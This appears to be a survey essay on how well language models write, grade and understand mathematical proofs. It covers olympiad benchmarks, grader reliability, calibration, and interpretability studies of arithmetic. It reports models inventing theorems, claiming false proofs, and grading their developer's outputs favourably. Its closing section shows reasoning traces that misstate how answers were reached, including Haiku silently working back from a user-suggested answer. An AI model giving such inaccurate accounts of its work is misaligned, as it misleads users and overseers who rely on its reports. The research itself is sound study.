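At the IMO in July 2025, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned 83% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best publicly available model, earned 31.55%, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). In its own test on that contest, *MathArena* selected proofs by showing a model two at a time and asking which was better.

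*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models that summer. Its IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems, and human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The 30 basic problems are mostly reworded versions of existing ones, and the 30 advanced problems match the difficulty of a full IMO. IMO medallists wrote 18 of the advanced problems for the benchmark, six are altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and six come unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. A companion test has 400 altered olympiad problems with short answers.

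| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO gold version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.3% | 11.9% | 2.9% |

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were about equally good at short answers, but the Gemini model scored twice as high on the advanced proofs. The gap between short answers and advanced proofs was 46 points for GPT-5 and 14 for the gold-medal model. The two tests use different problems, so these gaps do not measure how often a correct answer lacked a proof. Google DeepMind also built the benchmark and used it while developing the gold-medal model.

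Some models did much worse on the newly written problems than on the USAMO problems. A more expensive version of Grok 4 scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems but 11.1% on the new ones, and o3 scored 52.4% and 15.1%. The gold-medal model scored 69.0% and 61.1%. The Luong team suspects that some models were overfitted to known contests.

Scores continued to rise. In December 2025 the organisers of the Putnam competition agreed to mark solutions they knew came from AI. A DeepSeek model in a harness earned 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The near-perfect scores on the USAMO and the full marks at the IMO followed in 2026. One of the models with full marks, Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of the three in its family, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

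A valid proof rules out guessing from a pattern, but it doesn't show how the system found the argument. In a Scientific American article on the 2025 results, IMO president Gregor Dolinar is quoted as saying that the organisation could not verify how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were reproducible.

### What graders find in failed proofs

Both early studies classified the mistakes. The types differ in what they suggest about understanding.

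The error in the circle problem is generalising from cases. Petrov and colleagues found that models often checked small numbers and then asserted that the pattern always held. Mahdavi and colleagues saw this, and answers found by trial and error, more often in problems with a final answer. Looking for patterns is a normal part of mathematics, and a model that does it well may be good at making conjectures. But presenting the pattern as a proof suggests that the model does not reliably distinguish evidence from proof, or that training has given it little reason to.

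Sometimes a model's solution has a recognisable plan but replaces the hardest step with "it is easy to show that". In Hamami and Morris's terms, one branch of the plan ends in an intention that the model has not carried out. Experts skip steps too, so a grader cannot always tell whether the writer could fill the gap. Here, however, the models had instructions to include every step, and o3-mini repeatedly called essential steps trivial.

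A subtler gap appeared in a problem about polynomials, where Claude 3.7 had to find a choice of roots that made every coefficient non-zero. It argued that two choices could not both make the *same* coefficient zero and concluded that one of them must work. The algebra looks sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because each choice might make a different coefficient zero.

Models also invented facts, which was the most common error in four of the five models that Mahdavi and colleagues tested. In all four of its attempts at the last USAMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders could not find. An invented theorem may show some grasp of the plan if it is exactly what the proof needs at that point. But a person who understands a proof also knows which parts they are taking on trust, and the model presented a claim it needed as a known result.

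Both research teams partly blame training that rewards only the final answer. One solution by QwQ, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supports this explanation. The problem asked for all positive integers *k* with a certain property, and QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it. It then submitted only the number 2, apparently because it expected the answer to be a single number. Grading only the final answer would have missed the useful work in this solution, and it also misses the gaps in others.

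Clear writing is a poor guide to whether a proof is valid. The USAMO graders praised the structure of o3-mini's solutions, even though they averaged 0.9 points out of 42. In 2026, human judges found GPT-5.4's proofs correct and easier to follow than other models' proofs, while Qwen3.5-397B left out important details and GLM 5 wrote long, confusing paragraphs.

### Proofs in a minimal formal language

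Graders of proofs written in ordinary prose have to decide how much detail is enough. A formal language removes that decision, but a model may fail in Lean because it does not know the library or the syntax. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a language so small that its rules fit in a short prompt. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, mostly concerns natural deduction, a way of writing proofs in which every line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a named rule.

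Suppose that *P* implies *Q* and *Q* implies *R*. To prove that *P* implies *R*, assume *P*. The first premise gives *Q*, and the second then gives *R*, so *P* implies *R*. If someone instead assumes *Q* and infers *P*, a program can reject that line without checking the rest. The letters have no particular meaning, so remembered facts about primes or triangles don't help.

ProofGrid has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts and fill in missing steps. The checking program ignores small slips in notation and reports the first real error. This distinguishes models that had no workable plan from models that carried out a good plan badly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models and found many of the second kind. The strongest were often surprisingly good at proof strategy but still made mistakes in individual steps.

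Answer scores hid large differences in proof writing:

| Model | MATH 500, final answers | A basic ProofGrid task, written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |

In this comparison, only Gemini did as well on proofs as on answers. The two tests cover different material, so this doesn't mean Gemini could prove every answer it gave. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had done slightly better than o3 on the AIME, a contest that grades only final answers. No model has yet solved ProofGrid's hardest tasks.

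The most revealing test checks whether a model judges an inference the same way in its own proof and in isolation. Models often wrote proofs containing a false step, then correctly rejected that step when they saw it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and found a high degree of it even in leading models. At least some of the errors therefore came from failing to use an ability the models had, rather than from ignorance of the rules. If understanding consists of abilities that support one another, as Avigad suggests, this is a partial failure of understanding, though a milder one than having no idea what follows from what.

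### How well people and models grade proofs

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes how coordinators settle marks using confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among themselves. Experts working separately agree less. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted mistakes that should lose a known number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of them and grades within one point of each other to 85%.

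People agree more when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. The Open Proof Corpus contains over 5,000 proofs by language models, and human evaluators accepted 43% of them. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that people judged correctness with 90.4% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, with 85.4%. Models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs.

Only months earlier, models had been nearly useless at grading solutions to hard problems. When Mahdavi and colleagues showed them a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which was correct, the models chose the right one between 46% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the USAMO study, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9, even though o3-mini had a marking scheme and a correct solution to compare them with.

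Presentation seems to have affected these grades. o3-mini gave QwQ's solutions 23.8 points, while human graders gave them 1.2. It gave its lowest marks to two models that often mixed several attempts in one answer. Petrov and colleagues suggest that simple attempts were easier for the grader to interpret, but they also describe many of QwQ's solutions as chaotic, so this explanation is uncertain. o4-mini's grades were closer to the human ones, but it favoured solutions from models made by its own developer, OpenAI, by 41.3%.

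Newer models grade much better, though not equally well. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team had three models grade each solution and then reviewed all the results by hand:

| Solutions by | After human review | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
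| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 was almost exactly right. The other two were accurate on the best solutions but too generous to the weaker ones, where the ability to find errors matters most. The human reviewers started from the automatic grades, which may have slightly inflated the agreement.

A grader can also rank models well while often misjudging individual proofs. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro whose average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with those of experts on the advanced problems. But when models had to sort 1,000 single proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, the best got only 54.0% right. The models had no reference solution or marking scheme for this harder task. Averaging also reduces random error. If each grade is off by about two points at random, the average over 30 problems is off by only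 about 2/√30 ≈ 0.4. And a grader that added a point to every score could still have a correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't measure constant bias.

Ospanov and colleagues use a stricter measure, quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − *D*(observed) / *D*(chance)

Here *D*(observed) is the average squared difference between two graders' marks, and *D*(chance) is what it would be if someone paired their marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two experts reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models matched them. The study also tested a method in which a model defends each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judges which defence is fairest, making more attempts at the grades still in doubt. This raised kappa by 26.4% over the best earlier method. All 48 solutions concern the same six published problems, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

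### Why the share of valid proofs matters

Suppose that 30% of the proofs a grader receives are valid, and that it accepts 90% of the valid ones and 15% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 270 valid and 105 invalid ones. Only 72% of the accepted proofs are valid, although the grader is right about most proofs of either kind. The same grader does far better or worse when the mix changes:

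| Valid proofs among those submitted | Valid proofs among those accepted | Accepted proofs to read for each valid one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 30% | 72% | 1.4 |
| 3% | 16% | 6.4 |

A grader that works well on olympiad problems may therefore be of little use on research problems that models rarely solve. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a harness produces 16 invalid proofs, and the grader accepts each with an independent probability of 15%, the chance that the grader accepts at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%.

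Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, an October 2026 study, give a general formula for the last column. If *p* is the share of valid proofs, *a* the share of valid ones accepted and *b* the share of invalid ones accepted, an expert has to read

1 + (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa*)

accepted proofs for each valid one. When *p* is small, the surest way to save experts' time is to reduce *b*. This matters for research problems such as those in First Proof, which need specialist referees. But a grader can make *b* zero by rejecting everything, so Nie and colleagues limit how many valid proofs it may lose.

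Their system, OSVerify, divides grading between two models. One repeatedly splits the proof into smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. The other takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Checking a specific suspected error turned out to be much easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model's score for separating good from bad rose from 0.68 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models in ProofGrid likewise recognised bad steps in isolation that they had missed while writing.

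Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the grader to solve. When allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, OSVerify rejected 70% of the invalid ones on a set of Putnam problems, compared with 38% when the model graded each whole proof many times and took a vote. Training the error checker raised OSVerify's rate to 90%. On research-level problems, OSVerify rejected 58% of invalid proofs and voting rejected 36%. Even after training, which raised OSVerify's rate to 62%, more than a third of the invalid proofs would still have reached an expert. The team also reports that the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked.

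## Explaining, applying and knowing what one does not know

A student whose written proof earns full marks may still have to defend it in an oral examination. The examiner might ask where the proof uses a certain assumption, or what the student would try if the method failed. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, advises universities to ask such questions more often, because students can earn marks on a written exam for a rehearsed proof without showing whether they could spot the error in a false one.

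Examiners can ask a model the same things. Someone can solve problems well and still lack any of these abilities:

- Using a concept, which means recognising and producing examples as well as stating the definition.
- Finding the flaw in a false proof, which means naming the first step that fails.
- Saying where a proof needs an assumption, and what goes wrong without it.
- Judging one's chance of solving a problem before trying it.
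- Declining to answer when one has no solution.

A solver can follow a memorised method without grasping the concept behind it, or write a valid proof without noticing which step depends on which assumption. Ordinary tests also give no marks for admitting ignorance.

### Defining a concept and using it

When a student defines a concept correctly, a teacher often concludes that the student understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this inference works for people but may not work for machines. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Only one rule, *f*₀, is correct.

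People get concepts wrong in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore catch everyone who has a wrong rule, and Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. But a model might have a wrong rule that no person would have, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

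They looked for such cases by asking seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

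| Task after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 55% | 27.5% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 40% | 40% |

The published rate for the yes-or-no task is twice the error rate, so that guessing gives a rate of 100%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the problem look bigger, but it wrongly halves the other two rates too, which were never doubled. Its stronger objections are that the study did not give the tasks to people, and that students also memorise definitions they can't use, so a definition alone is a poor test of understanding even for them. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this with a simulation in which they credited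 a model with a concept only if it also classified several examples correctly. The model's later answers improved only modestly.

Game theory is the closest of the three subjects to mathematics, and its results vary widely. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified about 9% of the examples but failed 63% of the production tasks. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of their production tasks. Each model had only one attempt per concept, and some tasks were fiddly, such as filling a 3 × 3 table with payoffs that are all different and give a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong.

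The study also tested whether models were consistent, by having each one produce examples and non-examples of a concept and later classify them. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers in 32% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. This suggests that training for reasoning had already removed much of the inconsistency. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models.

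*CORE* (2025) looked for the same gap in mathematics by asking models that had just failed an exercise to describe the concept it tested. Most of the time they described it correctly. One example is the rational root theorem, which says that if a fraction in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, its numerator divides the constant term and its denominator divides the leading coefficient. The equation 2*x* − 3 = 0 has the solution 3/2, where 3 divides −3 and 2 divides 2. GPT-4o could state the theorem but went wrong when a problem swapped numerator and denominator. Because the test began with failed exercises, it doesn't measure how often a model that can state a theorem will misuse it.

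*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on newer models, and its results now include GPT-5.4. Mathematicians wrote 77 research-level problems and graded the models' proofs without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the problems completely. Across all models, graders saw fundamental misunderstandings of a concept in 10% of solutions. That figure is rough, because when several graders marked the same solution, they agreed on about 90% of the scores but less often on judgements of this kind.

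### Finding flaws and missing assumptions

A grader can correctly reject a proof for the wrong reason, so *FaithSieve* (2026) uses two measures of accuracy. The grader must either call a proof correct or give the number of the first step that makes it unreliable. Binary accuracy is how often the grader is right about whether the proof is valid, and exact accuracy also requires the right step. Suppose half of 100 proofs are valid and the other half each have one faulty step out of ten. A grader that rejects every proof and names a step at random will have a binary accuracy of 50% but an exact accuracy of about 5%.

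*Hard2Verify* (2025) sets this kind of task for olympiad-level proofs divided into steps. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to stop at the first error, quote it and explain it. The explanation is useful because a model that finds the error by luck is unlikely to explain it well.

Finding a missing assumption can be harder, because every line may look fine. Glickenstein suggests asking students about the claim that if a sequence of functions converges at every point, and the areas under them converge too, then the functions converge uniformly (at all points at a common rate). The functions *xⁿ* between 0 and 1 show that this is false. They shrink to 0 at every point below 1, and the area under them, 1/(*n* + 1), also shrinks to 0, but each function still equals 1 at *x* = 1. The student then has to state a similar theorem that is true, such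 as Dini's theorem, which says that if a sequence of continuous functions on a closed interval decreases at every point to a continuous limit, it converges uniformly. The limit of *xⁿ* jumps from 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, so the example also shows why Dini's theorem requires a continuous limit.

*FLAWS* (2025), a test of how well models find errors in scientific papers, scores faulty assumptions separately from faulty proofs and algorithms. GPT-5 beat the other models on proofs and algorithms but practically tied with DeepSeek Reasoner on assumptions. Some of the errors in the test came from GPT-5 itself, which may have affected the comparison.

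AI has also helped find errors that experts missed. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of 350 very hard problems with short answers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection.

A model can write down the evidence against a statement and still fail to recognize that the statement is false. *QEDBENCH* (2026) quotes an expert who graded o3-deep-research's supposed proof of a false statement in algebra. According to the expert, the model had done all the work needed to show that the statement was false, and then asserted that it was true. Schmitt's team found that errors in research-level proofs often consist of a single false claim that the model presents as a well-known result. Different models sometimes made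 the same false claim independently, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a step is right.

### Judging one's own chances

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks, with many copies running in parallel. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model resolved nine of the other 87, with proofs or counterexamples checked in Lean, while its forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54.

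| Forecast | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score measures how far forecasts are from what happened:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant forecast of 10% about 0.09. The model's forecasts were still informative, because a conjecture that it resolved had a higher forecast than one that it didn't in about 71% of possible pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

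Some of the overconfidence comes from how the model chose the conjectures. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will pick many that are harder than they look. But the model also repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a nearly complete proof, a mistake familiar to mathematicians. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model it tested overestimated its success, on 1,140 programming tasks that the models had not chosen. Most could still rank the tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance.

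A model can rank problems by difficulty without knowing its own abilities, because some problems are hard for every model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of general difficulty. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, a model that says it can solve a problem should do better on it than one that says it can't. The correlation between differences in self-assessment and differences in performance (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) averaged 0.025 on olympiad-level problems and 0.072 on the MATH benchmark. Moran and Whiting infer that models share a sense of which questions are hard and differ mainly in how readily they say yes. A model's self-assessment predicts other models' results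 about as well as it predicts that model's own.

Moran and Whiting accept that the models' results follow a largely common pattern, but the shared sense of difficulty matches that pattern mostly on questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. On the olympiad-level problems, the correlation between the shared sense of difficulty and the models' results fell from 0.43 to 0.08 when they kept only questions on which the models disagreed. This weakens the objection that, if all models find the same problems hard, a model that knows what models in general can do is nearly as well off as one that knows its own abilities.

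The MATH result was higher for a different reason. Reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, and the effect appeared only when Moran and Whiting paired them with models that had no reasoning training. They don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. This definition is strict, since a student asked whether she can do an integral may well try the first few steps. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) enforces a similar distinction by telling the model that it fails the task if it starts solving. Moran and Whiting also asked only for a yes or no, so their method could miss finer differences in confidence.

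A model may produce more information about its chances of solving a problem than it reports. For GPT-4o on MATH, Moran and Whiting built a simple statistical predictor from features of the question and the model's reasoning about whether it could solve it, such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "stuck". The predictor ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own predictions. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a similar predictor on a model's internal activity just before it began to write. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, this predictor ranked such pairs correctly 78% of the time when the model reasoned briefly, but 64% when it reasoned at length. They show that the signal differs from how hard students find a problem, but not whether it is specific to one model or common to many. Reading the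 signal also requires a separate program, so the model cannot yet report it to an examiner.

### Declining to answer

In *IMProofBench*, models almost always claimed a solution, even to the 23 problems that were open when submitted. Users strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing false proof. Schmitt and colleagues found no sign that the models knew their proofs were wrong.

Training may explain the habit. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only help. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes this by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if

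*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 this means more than 50%, and with λ = 4 more than 80%. The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate. If GPT-5.6 had relied on its forecasts with λ = 1, it would have answered nearly all the conjectures and scored about −69 points.

In fact it claimed very few solutions. Of the 100 conjectures, 75 remained open with only partial progress, because the harness accepted a solution only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. A system can therefore decline to answer even if the model inside it is overconfident. Declining can also hide a failure to see that a question is flawed. *Beyond Benchmarks* accounts for this in its false-statement test, which gives a model two points for saying the statement is false and one for merely not going along with it.

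### An oral examination on Euclid's proof

In 2023 Katherine Collins, Albert Jiang and colleagues built CheckMate, a platform where people ranging from students to mathematics professors worked on undergraduate problems with a language model and rated its replies. Participants sometimes rated incorrect replies as helpful. *IMProofBench* is more controlled but less like a conversation, because its follow-up questions are the same whatever the model answers, whereas an oral examiner chooses each question in response to the last answer. One of its problems asks for a formula that counts certain graphs for every whole number *g* from 2 upwards, and then for its values at *g* = 3, 8 and 10,000.

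Suppose a model has just given Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. An examiner could continue like this:

| Question | Good answer | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new prime always larger than those on the list? | No. The list 3, 7 gives 22 = 2 × 11, and 2 is new. | Guessing from the usual examples, which start with 2, 3, 5 and always give a larger prime |
| Where does the proof use the fact that the listed numbers are prime? | Nowhere. The list 4, 6 gives 25 and the prime 5. | A shallow rule that every assumption in an exercise matters |
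| Multiply some primes that end in 1, then multiply by 10 and add 1. The result ends in 1, so it has a new prime factor ending in 1. Is this right? | No. The list 11 gives 111 = 3 × 37. | Recall of whether the theorem is true |
| What could you add to the product instead of 1? | Any positive number that no listed prime divides. | Search, if the model answers in one short attempt |
| How likely are you to adapt the proof to primes of the form 5*k* + 2? Now try. | Unlikely, followed by an admission that it has no such proof. | A learned habit of always producing a proof |

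The argument in the third question has a true conclusion, that infinitely many primes end in 1, so a model can't reject it just by remembering that the conclusion is false. In the fourth, adding 6 to 2 × 3 × 5 gives 36, whose only prime factors, 2 and 3, are already in the product. The fifth is a trap because infinitely many primes do have the form 5*k* + 2, but M. Ram Murty showed in 1988 that no proof of Euclid's type, precisely defined, can establish this.

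One good answer is weak evidence of understanding, so the examiner should repeat the exam in fresh sessions with different numbers, limit the time and the number of attempts, and give the same questions to students. The Potemkin study did not include a comparison with students.

A model could also have learned good answers from text, much as students rehearse for oral exams. Textbooks explain where proofs use their assumptions, websites hold many experts' replies to students' questions, and Glickenstein's list of examination questions is public. The best protection is to make each question depend on the previous answer. If an examiner has ten reasonable follow-ups at each of five stages, there are 100,000 possible conversations about this proof, and very few of them will have been published.

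A model that handled most of those conversations well would need more than stored answers. It might still have learned to do this entirely from text, but people learn much of their mathematics from text too. On Avigad's view, such a model would understand the proof, though Searle would disagree.

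## What the model computes and whether its written reasoning reports it

An oral examiner sees only what a model writes, so Block's lookup-table problem arises even for simple sums. A program could add two numbers below 100 by looking up the pair in a table of 10,000 stored sums or by adding the digits and carrying, and its answers would be the same either way.

Mistakes can be just as ambiguous. GPT-5.2 answered 10314 for 127 × 82, which is 100 too low. A student who adds 254 and 10160 but forgets to carry the 1 gets the same number. But a solver that calculates the last digits exactly and estimates the size of the answer could also get 10314, because its last two digits are right and it is off by only about 1%.

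Researchers have to examine a model's internal computation to find out which method it uses. They have done this for simple arithmetic and found that at least one model adds by a different method from the one in its written explanation.

### Tracing a computation

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model can read all of them, but interpreting them is hard because a single neuron (the unit that produces one activation) often responds to several unrelated things.

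Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", which replace the model's neurons and more often represent something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, software worked backwards from one output token and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the others. The researchers then removed the weak links and grouped similar features to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to build these graphs.

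An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change activations in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In their introductory example, Haiku answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

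### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to adding something near 57, then to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and finally to a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its features respond to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and another feature links this pair to a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

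This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. The candidates on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is nearer.

The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as most people's addition does. Haiku also uses this table when the text contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 was active when Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 in a reference to the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result, for example to work out (4 + 5) × 3.

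The method is therefore much more compact than a table of 10,000 sums, though part of it is a table. Other tasks use the same part, so the method has some of the structure Avigad expects of an ability and partly fits what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding.

When the researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku had described the schoolbook method without using it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate, so nothing in this training requires its explanations to match its method.

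### Rotations and narrow rules

Some networks add by a more elegant method. In clock arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after reaching a fixed limit, so with a limit of 10, 5 + 7 gives 2. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who took apart a small network trained on such sums and found that it treated addition as rotation around a circle. With a limit of 10, each step is a turn of 36°. The number 5 is then a turn of 180° and 7 a turn of 252°. Together they make 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. The network represents these turns by sines and cosines, and combines them with identities such as

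cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This is a general method, since it works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

Larger models may do something similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that rises as it turns. A point's position on the helix can record both a number's place in a repeating cycle and its overall size. The paper proposes that the models add by rotating along this curve.

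Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four models from 2021 to 2024 do arithmetic by combining many simple rules. They gave a model a prompt such as 226 − 68, replaced some of its activations with those from an unrelated sum such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to get most answers right. One of these neurons responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely. If another neuron does the same for numbers that end in 8, the leading candidates are 158, 168 and 178, and a few more rules of this kind can make 158 the most likely answer.

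For each of the four basic operations, 91% of the most important neurons fitted a recognisable type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following an algorithm. They think the wave-like patterns other researchers have found are one part of this mechanism.

Haiku's two paths are also heuristics, so these findings are less contradictory than they appear. They differ most in what they predict for unfamiliar numbers. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 is useless for an answer of 15,000, while carrying works for numbers of any length. Networks can learn a complete method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network on addition and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases such as 99999 + 1, where the carry passes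 through every digit. They then reused its addition circuits in a network that also subtracts.

All this research concerns sums that a model answers in one step, and the models tested were small or are now old. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit may use a different method.

### Testing whether a reasoning trace is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace or explanation reports what produced the answer. It is separate from correctness. If a model recalls an answer and then constructs a valid proof of it, the proof is correct but does not report how the model found the answer. A trace can also be faithful but incorrect, as when it records an error the model made in reaching its answer.

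A common test is to add a hint to a question, check whether the hint changes the model's answer, and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a suggested answer affected Haiku's reasoning. The problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 (the true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755), and the attribution graph showed that it had obtained this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, so its written reasoning was unfaithful. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning arrived at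 those instead. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it calculated the root and kept to the correct answer whatever they suggested, so its reasoning was faithful.

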